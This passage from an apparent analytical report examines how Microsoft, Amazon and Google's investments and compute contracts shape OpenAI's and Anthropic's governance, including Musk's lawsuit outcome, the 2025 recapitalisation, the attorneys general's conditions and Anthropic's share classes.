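Campbell testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced. OpenAI later added Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies the security of AI models. Summers resigned in November 2025 after the release of his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein. Of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo remains on the board.

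The settlement did not change the nonprofit's legal powers, so the new directors could still have dismissed Altman. But both they and Altman knew what had happened to the previous directors. To dismiss him again, a board would first have to win over senior staff and find out what Microsoft would do, and it could hardly do either without Altman hearing about it.

### The outcome of Musk's lawsuit

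Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, then in federal court that August. The defendants included OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, which he accused of helping the others. He sought up to $134 billion, according to GeekWire, and later asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also wanted the court to remove Altman from the board.

The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had filed his claims too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that she said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. The claims against Microsoft failed as a matter of law once the jury rejected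 the claims against OpenAI, according to *Musk loses OpenAI court battle*.

The verdict form shows that the jury answered only the questions about time limits and did not decide on the allegations themselves (The Decoder, 2026). The court therefore did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI abandon its mission. The sworn testimony is still useful, although Nadella was defending his company, and Altman and the former directors were defending their own conduct.

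The court also did not decide whether the nonprofit had made a fair bargain. Schizer testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in Microsoft's 2023 investment, and again when OpenAI restructured in 2025, without properly assessing what it would get in return. Randall Jackson, one of Microsoft's lawyers, pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked whether the nonprofit lacked the money for any part of its mission. Schizer answered that OpenAI could have had more if the board had done its duty, but he could not say how much more because he had not valued OpenAI's technology.

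Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

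## How Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their agreement in 2025 and 2026

While Musk's lawsuit was pending, OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company he was suing over. On 28 October 2025, its for-profit arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit in charge of it took the name OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI called this a recapitalisation because investors exchanged their old claims on future profits for shares. According to Fortune, the change lifted a limit on fundraising that dated from the 2019 deal with Microsoft. The plan took nearly a year to negotiate and reportedly caused tension between OpenAI and Microsoft.

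### What Microsoft received for its consent

OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to change its structure under their original contract, which gave Microsoft bargaining power. Microsoft received roughly 27% of the new company, a stake worth about $135 billion, for an investment of about $12 billion. According to OpenAI, the stake would have been 32.5% without its recent funding rounds, so the lower figure reflects dilution by new investors rather than a concession by Microsoft.

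Microsoft's return no longer has a cap, so the nonprofit gave up its right to everything above the cap. It received shares instead, which were worth about $200 billion by the time of the trial. The nonprofit no longer has to wait for OpenAI to earn hundreds of billions of dollars in profit, but it will receive much less than it would have under the old terms if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders once imagined.

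OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In return, Microsoft dropped its right of first refusal, which had let it match any rival's offer before OpenAI could rent compute elsewhere. OpenAI published no end date for these purchases, so outsiders can't tell how much it has to spend each year.

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now ran until 2032 and included models built after AGI, which the old contract would have excluded. Its access to OpenAI's research was to end in 2030, or earlier if OpenAI reached AGI. "Research" meant the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its systems and the models it keeps for internal use. It did not include the architecture of other models, their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the code that runs them. Microsoft would therefore lose access to some of the methods for building the next model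 but could keep running the models it had.

OpenAI's board could no longer decide alone that the company had built AGI, because an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. The change was sensible because neither company was a neutral judge. Verified AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's revenue-share payments, so OpenAI stood to save billions of dollars a year by declaring it early. But the announcement did not name the experts, explain who would choose them or give the definition they would apply.

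Several new terms let the companies do things that the old contract had apparently restricted. Microsoft could now pursue AGI by itself or with other partners, although any model it built with OpenAI's technology before a declaration of AGI had to stay below a compute limit. That limit was far above the size of the systems then used for leading models, so it had little immediate effect. OpenAI could develop some products with other companies and sell API access to US national security agencies on any cloud. It could also release open-weight models, which anyone can download, if they met certain capability criteria.

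The last permission is relevant to OpenAI's secrecy. OpenAI had cited competition and safety when it stopped publishing details of its best models. If it also needed Microsoft's agreement to give a model away, the contract may have been another reason, unrelated to safety.

### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could both have gone to court to stop OpenAI's restructuring plan. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case is all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review in October 2024, when OpenAI intended to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business altogether. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, describes the original plan as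 a typical public benefit corporation beside a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety.

OpenAI gave up that plan in 2025 after pressure from Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. Jennings then set conditions for not opposing the new one. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists them:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
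- On safety and security questions, directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must have no seat on the company's board.
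- The nonprofit gets access to the company's research, models and staff.

The attorneys general also arranged to keep monitoring OpenAI. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, members of the nonprofit's board must report to them twice a year, and the company's senior people must do so every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before accepting any limit on its governance rights. Bonta secured a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California.

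The rule on safety is stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to weigh its mission against shareholders' interests, because it does not let directors put profit first on questions of safety. Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise the campaign, counted this rule among the "silver linings" of the outcome. Its weakness is that the same directors will usually be the first to decide whether a question concerns safety. They could, for instance, describe a decision to launch a product a month early as purely commercial.

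Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks the nonprofit board's dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but Altman returned within five days, so the episode does little to refute Weissman. The overlap between the two boards also supports his view, since the nonprofit board's power to remove the company's directors means little if most of its members would be removing themselves.

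None of Delaware's conditions mentions Microsoft. The safety committee oversees OpenAI and the affiliates it controls, which do not include Microsoft. As worded, the conditions would let the committee stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but would give it no direct authority over Microsoft if Microsoft tested one on its own customers, as it did with GPT-4 in India in 2022. Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI come with "appropriate safety guardrails", which OpenAI has not described. These guardrails may address this, but the attorneys general did not make OpenAI publish them.

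### Amazon's $50 billion

Four months later, on 27 February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a $110 billion funding round that also included SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia. The round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, according to GeekWire. At that valuation, Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $197 billion, but the new shares would have reduced the stake to roughly 23% unless Microsoft bought some too.

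Amazon was to invest only $15 billion at the start. The other $35 billion depends on conditions that OpenAI (2026) did not specify. EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI* gives a deadline of 31 December 2028, citing securities filings. *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment* (2026), an article on a financial data site, cites unnamed sources who say OpenAI must achieve AGI or list its shares on the stock market. If that is right, Amazon has given OpenAI a $35 billion incentive to go public, since a listing is much easier to arrange and prove than AGI. But the report is too thinly sourced to rely on, and OpenAI has its own reasons to want access to public markets.

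In return, OpenAI extended a $38 billion contract with AWS by $100 billion over eight years. It also agreed to use enough of Amazon's own Trainium AI chips to draw about two gigawatts, roughly the electrical output of two large nuclear reactors. The announcement lists conditions for most of Amazon's investment but none for OpenAI's spending. OpenAI promised to spend an additional two dollars on AWS for every dollar Amazon may invest. This is a larger version of the circular spending that the FTC staff described.

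OpenAI needed the capacity, and it said the agreement would make its models cheaper to run. But Amazon, unlike an ordinary lender, cared which chips OpenAI used, because it wants large customers for its Trainium chips and they cannot switch quickly. Amazon also became the only outside cloud company that can distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses to build and manage AI agents. Amazon's developers gained access to customised OpenAI models for the company's consumer products.

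The Amazon deal could not infringe Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API. That right covered "stateless" APIs, which treat each request as new, so a customer's software has to resend the earlier conversation each time. OpenAI and Amazon planned a "stateful" system, which would remember previous work and keep track of an agent's tools and permissions. OpenAI argued that businesses need this for agents that work on long projects. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* points out that the distinction also had a legal purpose, because a stateful system fell outside Microsoft's exclusive right.

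OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement the same day that the Amazon deal did not change their agreement (OpenAI, 2026). Azure would host Frontier and any stateless calls that came out of the work with Amazon. Microsoft would also receive its usual share of revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers, so it could earn money from Amazon's sales.

The two companies may have agreed less than they appeared to in public. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm that follows the company. A lawsuit would have depended on the distinction between stateless and stateful requests, and Microsoft would have been suing one of its largest customers.

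### The amendment of April 2026

Two months after insisting that nothing had changed, the companies rewrote their main commercial terms. They announced the amendment on 27 April 2026.

| | Terms from October 2025 | Terms from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can sell | API only through Azure until AGI; some other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, though they normally reach Azure first |
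| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% revenue share until the panel verified AGI | 20% through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of its revenue from OpenAI products | None |
| Effect of reaching AGI | Ends exclusivity, research access and the revenue share | No effect on the revenue share |
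| Microsoft's access to research | Until 2030 or verified AGI | Not mentioned in the announcement |

OpenAI's products launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support the capabilities they need and chooses not to. Apart from that, OpenAI can sell them on any cloud, which removes the clearest restriction Microsoft had placed on its business.

Microsoft stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI from the OpenAI products it resells. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes this as the exchange for ending exclusivity. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to the announcement on Microsoft's blog. Willison reads this phrase as the end of the AGI clause. He is surely right about the payments, but the announcement mentions neither the expert panel nor Microsoft's research rights,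 so the panel may still have a small role in those rights.

The cap on OpenAI's payments could save it a lot of money. The companies did not publish the cap, but Particle News' *OpenAI–Microsoft deal caps revenue share at $38 billion* repeats a figure that has appeared in several press reports. At a rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach $38 billion after $190 billion of sales, or an average of $38 billion a year from 2026 to 2030. That average is less than double the annual rate it had reached by the end of 2025, so OpenAI could stop paying well before the deadline if it keeps growing quickly. Under the old terms, it would have kept paying until the panel verified AGI, which might have taken much longer.

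Amazon's arrival probably explains the timing. Amazon wanted to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers, and OpenAI wanted those customers, but every ordinary API call would have had to run on Azure, a competitor to Amazon's cloud. As a shareholder, Microsoft gains when OpenAI sells more through Amazon, and it collects 20% of those sales until the cap takes effect. Microsoft gave up an advantage for Azure that had become difficult to defend. In return, it no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of its revenue, and AGI would no longer end its income from OpenAI.

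Some reports from July 2026 seem to describe another revision, but at least one appears to repeat news from April. Malik (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* on 28 July that the companies had changed their partnership "again". Every change he lists, from the non-exclusive licence to the capped payments, was already in the April announcement. A Chinese business report published ten days later also dates the latest update to April.

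### How much Microsoft depends on OpenAI

Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights just as OpenAI was becoming one of its biggest customers. It recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including revenue-share payments, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). That was about 7% of the $331.8 billion total in Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to regulators. In the next quarter, Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI, about two-thirds more than in an average quarter of the previous year. Bishop notes that the sum exceeded Microsoft's revenue from either search and advertising or Windows licences and Surface devices.

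Most of the money probably pays for compute. At the end of 2025 OpenAI's annualized sales were a little over $20 billion, so a 20% revenue share would be about $4 billion a year. Even if sales grew rapidly in early 2026, revenue sharing could explain only a modest part of the $24.1 billion. Investors would like to know the exact split. Jackson Ader, an analyst at the investment bank KeyBanc, said he would think better of Microsoft's AI services if they accounted for more of the total.

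Microsoft depends on OpenAI much more heavily for its AI revenue. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported in August that OpenAI accounted for about 70% of it, and 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, explains the arithmetic. Nadella told investors in April that the AI business was selling at a rate of more than $37 billion a year, up 123%. Steady growth at that pace implies about $34 billion for the full financial year, and the $24.1 billion from OpenAI is 71% of that. The estimate is reasonable but rough, because Microsoft has not said whether it counts all of OpenAI's payments, including the revenue share, as AI revenue.

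These sales may be less profitable than they look, but Microsoft does not disclose its margin on them. Its gross margin across all cloud services fell to 66% in the same year, mainly because of spending on AI infrastructure, though that spending also serves other customers. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June, equal to about three months of average sales. Because sales were growing so fast, the balance may reflect normal payment terms.

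OpenAI's effect on Microsoft's reported profit is smaller. The investment added $5.0 billion to a net income of $133.7 billion, mostly through a one-off accounting gain from the recapitalisation. A year earlier it had reduced net income by $3.6 billion. Microsoft could absorb a fall in the value of its OpenAI shares, but losing OpenAI's orders would be harder to absorb because it has been building data centres rapidly. The total cost of the servers, network equipment and software it owned rose from $133 billion to $216 billion in a single year. Microsoft depreciates its servers over two to six years, so it would have to find other customers for them quickly.

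Microsoft has started to reduce its reliance on OpenAI's models. In June 2026 it released seven of its own MAI models, for tasks such as image editing, speech and coding. It has also added Anthropic's Claude to parts of Copilot, its AI assistant, and invested in Anthropic and the French lab Mistral. The Anthropic stake produced a gain of $3.2 billion in the quarter to June, according to Microsoft (2026). These steps give Microsoft other models to offer if OpenAI's disappoint. They do much less to replace OpenAI as a customer for compute, because only another lab with enormous compute bills could do that.

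### Whether OpenAI became more independent

OpenAI is more independent of Microsoft than it was in 2023. It can sell through any cloud and rent compute from any provider, so a dispute with Microsoft would no longer threaten its whole supply of compute. If ChatGPT ran out of capacity again, as it did in early 2023, OpenAI could ask Amazon for more.

In return for that freedom, OpenAI has promised to spend more money with more companies. Its $250 billion Azure commitment and two AWS contracts total $388 billion, about nineteen years of sales at the rate it had reached by the end of 2025. At the rate it paid Microsoft in the quarter to September 2026, OpenAI would need about six years to spend the Azure portion, even if all those payments counted toward it. OpenAI needs very high sales to meet these commitments, so it is less free than before to go back to being mainly a research lab.

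This pressure came from OpenAI's choice to train ever larger models and serve hundreds of millions of people. Any supplier, not just Microsoft or Amazon, would have wanted a firm commitment before building data centres for it. Individual investors influenced narrower terms, such as Azure's early access to new products, the use of Trainium chips and Amazon's exclusive right to distribute Frontier. OpenAI accepted the Frontier restriction while it was still trying to get out of a similar one with Microsoft.

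Having several partners changes what any one of them can ask of OpenAI. In November 2023 Nadella objected to possible directors because they had ties to Google or Amazon, and Altman accepted the objection. Amazon is now one of OpenAI's largest backers, so OpenAI would have far less reason to accept that objection today.

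## Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic

OpenAI depended on one main partner for about six years, while Anthropic has had more than one since 2023, when Google and Amazon both invested. Microsoft became a third in November 2025. All three also make models that compete with Anthropic's.

### What the investors have paid and promised

Announcements of these deals usually combine money already paid with money that may come later. For example, Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Amazon invested $5 billion in April 2026, with an option for up to $20 billion more. The additional $20 billion was a financing facility, which Anthropic can draw on only as Amazon delivers compute. Anthropic could draw nothing at the start, according to Amazon's (2026) quarterly report filed that month.

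| Date | Investor | Money paid | Money promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| By October 2023 | Google | $550 million | Up to $2 billion more |
| Late 2023 to late 2025 | Amazon | $8.0 billion | |
| November 2025 | Microsoft | | Up to $5 billion |
| February 2026 | Microsoft | Part of the $5 billion | The rest of it |
| March 2026 | Google | About $10.0 billion | Up to $30 billion more, on conditions |
| April 2026 | Amazon | $5.0 billion | Up to $20 billion more, as it delivers compute |
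| By June 2026 | Amazon | Another $5.0 billion | $15 billion of the $20 billion left |
| November 2026 | Google and Microsoft | Part of a $26.0 billion share sale | Google's remaining promise falls by up to $10 billion |

Amazon had paid $18 billion by the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). How much Microsoft has paid is less clear. *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes Anthropic as saying that its February funding round included "a portion" of what Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia had promised.

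Google's commitments are the hardest to follow. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Google had committed another $40 billion. Google spent about $10 billion of that on shares immediately, which leaves the $30 billion that Rijo found in the contracts filed with the S-1. But Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, interprets the prospectus as limiting Google's further investment to $20 billion. Google may have invested $10 billion in Anthropic's next funding round and reduced its commitment by the same amount, as Amazon did with its second $5 billion. Another $10 billion of shares at the public offering would then bring Google's total close to the $33 billion that Lichtenberg reported in November.

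### What Anthropic promised in return

Anthropic's S-1 of October 2026 gave the minimum it must spend with each of the three cloud providers. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) raised the figure for Google from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. In *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Sean (2026) calculated the yearly averages below.

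| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spending | $110.0 billion | $121.3 billion | $44.9 billion |
| Period | May 2026 to April 2036 | April 2026 to July 2033 | November 2026 to June 2033 |
| Average per year | $11.0 billion | $16.5 billion | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic owes these amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Amazon or Google, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. It can cancel any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, though it can also drop parts of the Microsoft contract if Microsoft never delivers the capacity. That exception could be useful, because Microsoft told investors in October that some chips it rents from other companies were arriving late.

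The three minimums add up to $276.2 billion, or 31% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had then committed to compute and infrastructure. By 10 November, Anthropic's commitments had reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That figure excludes an order for capacity on Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031, which Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion.

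These promises are several times larger than the investments. Anthropic has committed to spend about six times as much on AWS as Amazon had paid by June, and nearly four times Lichtenberg's total on Google. It had already promised to spend $30 billion on Azure when Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. The investors' money can therefore cover only a fraction of the compute, and Anthropic has to get the rest from customers or other investors.

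### One investment, step by step

Amazon and Anthropic agreed on Amazon's $5.0 billion payment of April 2026 together with a new AWS contract.

1. **Cash to the lab.** Amazon paid $5.0 billion for non-voting preferred shares in Anthropic.
2. **Payment back for compute.** The minimum in the AWS contract averages $11.0 billion a year. At that rate Anthropic would pay the $5.0 billion back to Amazon in about five and a half months. Actual payments probably start lower and rise as Amazon finishes more data centres.
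3. **Cloud revenue.** An average quarter of the minimum is $2.75 billion. That would be 6% of the $46.0 billion in sales that Amazon (2026) reported for AWS in the third quarter. AWS kept 39% of its sales as operating profit, so at its usual margin it would earn about $1.9 billion on the $5.0 billion. A customer as large as Anthropic probably pays less than the usual price.
4. **Accounting gain.** Amazon revalues its private shares when somebody pays a new price for similar ones. In the spring a funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Amazon's preferred shares rose from $32.0 billion at the end of March to $92.5 billion at the end of June, a figure that the brokerage INDmoney takes from Amazon's filing. New purchases account for $10.0 billion of the increase and revaluation for the other $50.5 billion.

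Amazon does not report the gain on each purchase, but the gain on its April shares can be roughly estimated. The shares it bought in the spring round were already at the new price, so the gain came from the older shares and the April ones. The earlier value of the older shares plus the cost of the April shares was $37.0 billion. Together they ended the quarter at $87.5 billion, about 2.4 times as much. If the April shares rose by the same proportion, they were worth almost $12 billion by the end of June, a paper profit of nearly $7 billion in under three months.

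Amazon can spend the revenue it earns from selling cloud services to Anthropic, but not the gains it records when its Anthropic stake rises in value. Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion for the second quarter, which included $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, mostly from Anthropic. Yet over the twelve months to September, its spending on data centres and other property exceeded the cash from its operations by $42.4 billion. Fortune found a similar effect at Google's parent, Alphabet, where revalued stakes in private companies, mainly Anthropic, accounted for about $28.7 billion of a $62.6 billion profit in the first quarter. These companies' profits are a poor measure of their AI businesses unless such gains are excluded.

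### When circular spending is a risk

Companies have long lent customers the money to buy their products, and the chip company Broadcom has a similar arrangement with Anthropic. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of rent for the equipment it leases to Anthropic. Rijo reports that the notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter, and that Anthropic can never draw them as cash. Broadcom gets a sale but takes the risk that Anthropic can't pay later. Amazon and Google mostly take shares instead of interest, so they lose more if Anthropic fails and gain far more if it succeeds.

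Such financing is ordinary as long as outside customers eventually pay for the product. Anthropic did not meet that condition in the first half of 2025. It spent about twice its revenue on compute, so customers could have paid for at most about half of that spending, and investors had to cover the rest. Some of the cloud revenue that Amazon and Google earned from Anthropic that year is therefore poor evidence of demand for AI, because it may have come from their own investments.

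A year later compute cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue, and in the third quarter of 2026 it cost $9.9 billion against revenue of $17.0 billion. Revenue from customers now covers the compute bill, although those customers include the three cloud companies, which use Claude in their own work and products. Outside investors have also had more influence on the share price since the public offering. Both changes make the circular flow of money between Anthropic and its cloud investors less worrying than it was.

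The remaining danger is that Anthropic's revenue could fall while its bills stay fixed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that its customers can leave at any time. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to come due before the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate, so revenue would have to grow by more than half to cover those commitments alone.

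Growth of that size is quite likely for a company whose revenue rose by 47% in one quarter. Anthropic is also safe in the short run, since $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the public offering. But if demand stalled for several years, Amazon and Google would lose cloud orders just as their shares in Anthropic lost value and their new data centres stood partly empty. By Sean's calculation, Anthropic's commitment makes up about 19% of the work that AWS customers have ordered but not yet received.

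Investors would probably have their greatest influence over Anthropic in such a slump. Anthropic would need them to let it postpone payments or to put in more money, and they could ask for something in return. But they would also have strong reasons to keep such a large customer in business, so Anthropic would still have some bargaining power.

### Google's revenue targets

Google's funding commitment is the most directly tied to Anthropic's sales. Zinner reports that Anthropic can request the money until December 2030, but some of it depends on targets for revenue over the previous twelve months. If Anthropic misses a target, Google can defer that funding. Amazon's funding depends on how much compute Amazon delivers, so weak Claude sales alone would not delay it.

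A manager worried about missing a target might decide not to delay a model for more safety tests, or not to move researchers to work that no customer wants. A delay of a few weeks would have little effect on a twelve-month total, but withholding a model for half a year would have a much larger one, especially if competitors released similar models in the meantime.

Nobody has shown that the targets changed any decision. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded them, and it had drawn none of the money by the end of June. Google and Anthropic signed the agreement in March 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $14 billion in February and had passed $30 billion by April, so a target that looked demanding in March may have been easy to meet by the autumn. After its public offering, Anthropic could also manage without the last $10 billion or $20 billion from Google.

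Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic blacked out the targets in the contracts it published. With the figures and dates, they could see whether Anthropic had ever nearly missed a target and whether it had rushed out a product just before the deadline. The targets may also rise steeply before 2030. At OpenAI, Murati's notes recorded the revenue that Microsoft's leaders wanted before they invested again. No comparable document has emerged from Anthropic, but no lawsuit has forced it to hand over its executives' messages about its investors.

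### Engineering for Amazon's and Google's chips

Amazon and Google both design their own AI chips and want to show that labs can train leading models without Nvidia's. Anthropic is their most useful customer for this. In its first-quarter results, Amazon announced that Anthropic would take up to five gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, compared with about two for OpenAI. By then, Amazon's whole chip business had annualized sales of more than $20 billion.

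Anthropic also helps develop Amazon's Trainium chips. It announced in November 2024 that its engineers were working with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip designer, on future generations of Trainium and writing low-level code that controls the hardware directly. Amazon learns what a frontier lab needs, and it can use the improvements to sell Trainium to others, including Anthropic's competitors.

This work takes time from skilled engineers who could otherwise improve Claude or study its safety. The deals might also affect model design. Chips differ in how much memory they have and how fast they exchange data, so researchers may prefer ideas that run well on the chips they have been promised. An approach that needed quite different hardware would be expensive to pursue at a lab with a decade of Trainium and several years of TPUs on order.

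The engineering work is a documented effect of the partnership with Amazon. An effect on research is a reasonable guess, but neither company has described a project that Anthropic dropped or redesigned to suit a partner's chip. A lab with no cloud company among its shareholders would also have looked for an alternative to Nvidia, whose chips are expensive and scarce. OpenAI's decision to use Trainium does not show whether labs choose such chips because of investment or because they need an alternative to Nvidia, since OpenAI agreed to use Trainium when it took Amazon's investment.

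Amazon also carries some of the risk. It reports in a filing that its amended contract with Anthropic includes "contractual obligations related to the performance of AWS chips". Amazon does not explain these obligations, but they probably require its chips to meet a certain standard. If so, Anthropic used its position as a large customer to get a guarantee, rather than simply taking whatever hardware its investor wanted to sell.

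Anthropic has used much of its compute for research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving customers took less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026, and research and development took most of the rest. Large compute contracts have evidently not forced Anthropic to use its chips mainly for today's customers. But the research spending includes training the models it sells next, so it does not show how much of the work had no commercial purpose.

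### Sales through cloud marketplaces

Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic describes the arrangement in its prospectus as a "joint go-to-market approach" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). Anthropic signs its own contract with each customer.

This gives Anthropic a reason to build what the cloud providers' business customers ask for, such as security controls and tools for programmers. Anthropic also has to stay on good terms with companies that sell its competitors' products. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and SpaceX's Grok 4.7 to Bedrock, its service for using AI models, alongside several new versions of Claude. Amazon also began offering a service for building AI agents that runs on OpenAI's technology. If Amazon's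 sales staff recommended OpenAI first, Anthropic could lose a lot of business without any change to its contract.

Zinner reports that Amazon also has $6.2 billion in old interest-free loans to Anthropic outstanding, which have not converted into shares because Amazon's ownership is capped. When the loans fall due, Amazon can choose to recover them by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. The sum is small beside Anthropic's cash, so this would matter only if Anthropic were already in trouble.

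Cloud marketplaces did influence one Anthropic product. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a version of its full developer platform inside AWS that customers could use with their existing AWS accounts, controls and billing. Anthropic would have had no reason to build this version without Amazon's sales channel. It changes how customers buy Claude, but there is no sign that it changed how the model behaves or what Anthropic's researchers study.

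The growth from 11% to 48% is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Large companies would have wanted AI tools for programming and office work no matter which lab made them or how they bought them. OpenAI hired salespeople and pursued large companies years before Amazon could sell OpenAI's main models. Marketplaces probably helped Anthropic grow faster in a direction it had already chosen.

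Anthropic's dependence on the cloud providers may also have peaked. Lichtenberg puts their share of Anthropic's sales at 48% for the first half of 2026 and 44% for the first nine months. This implies a share of about 40% in the third quarter, when total revenue was growing quickly, so Anthropic's direct sales must have grown much faster than its sales through the clouds. One quarter is too little to establish a trend, but the drop is some evidence against the cloud providers gaining more power over Anthropic.

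### Whether several suppliers protect Anthropic

Anthropic's main defence of its independence is its choice of suppliers. It uses chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and says it manages its compute "as a single, fungible pool from multiple strategic partners", meaning that one supplier's capacity can stand in for another's. If Google demanded a say in Claude's design, Anthropic could in principle move the work to Amazon. Even Google's minimum is less than 14% of Anthropic's total commitments.

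Anthropic used this freedom in the third quarter of 2026, when it spent about $5 billion on short-term compute. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, cites this spending as the reason Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss. OpenAI did not have this freedom while its contract kept it on Azure.

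The protection has limits. If Anthropic stopped using Google's cloud, it would still owe Google the unspent part of its $121.3 billion commitment while paying Amazon for replacement capacity. Its suppliers also overlap. Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, leases Anthropic another $161.2 billion of equipment, much of which probably contains TPUs.

Having several partners protects Anthropic best against a demand that only one of them makes. If Google tried to influence Claude, Amazon would gain nothing by helping, and would take the extra business if Anthropic left Google. Having several partners offers much less protection when they all want the same thing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all earn more when Anthropic trains larger models and sells more of them, so none has a financial reason to support a decision to slow down.

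Anthropic's most flexible large contract is with SpaceX. After an initial period that ends in early 2027, Anthropic can cancel it with 90 days' notice. SpaceX, which has its own model to train, can do the same.

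## Who holds the votes at Anthropic

Amazon and Google have invested about $51 billion in Anthropic, but neither can vote for directors. Control belongs to Anthropic's founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the company's mission. Who has that power depends on the decision in question.

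### The five classes of shares

Anthropic's S-1 divides its stock into five classes, and only Class A trades on the stock market.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes, the same as Class A |
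| F | A company that belongs to seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on a few matters | None |

A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake to a pension fund, the fund could vote those shares, although Amazon could not.

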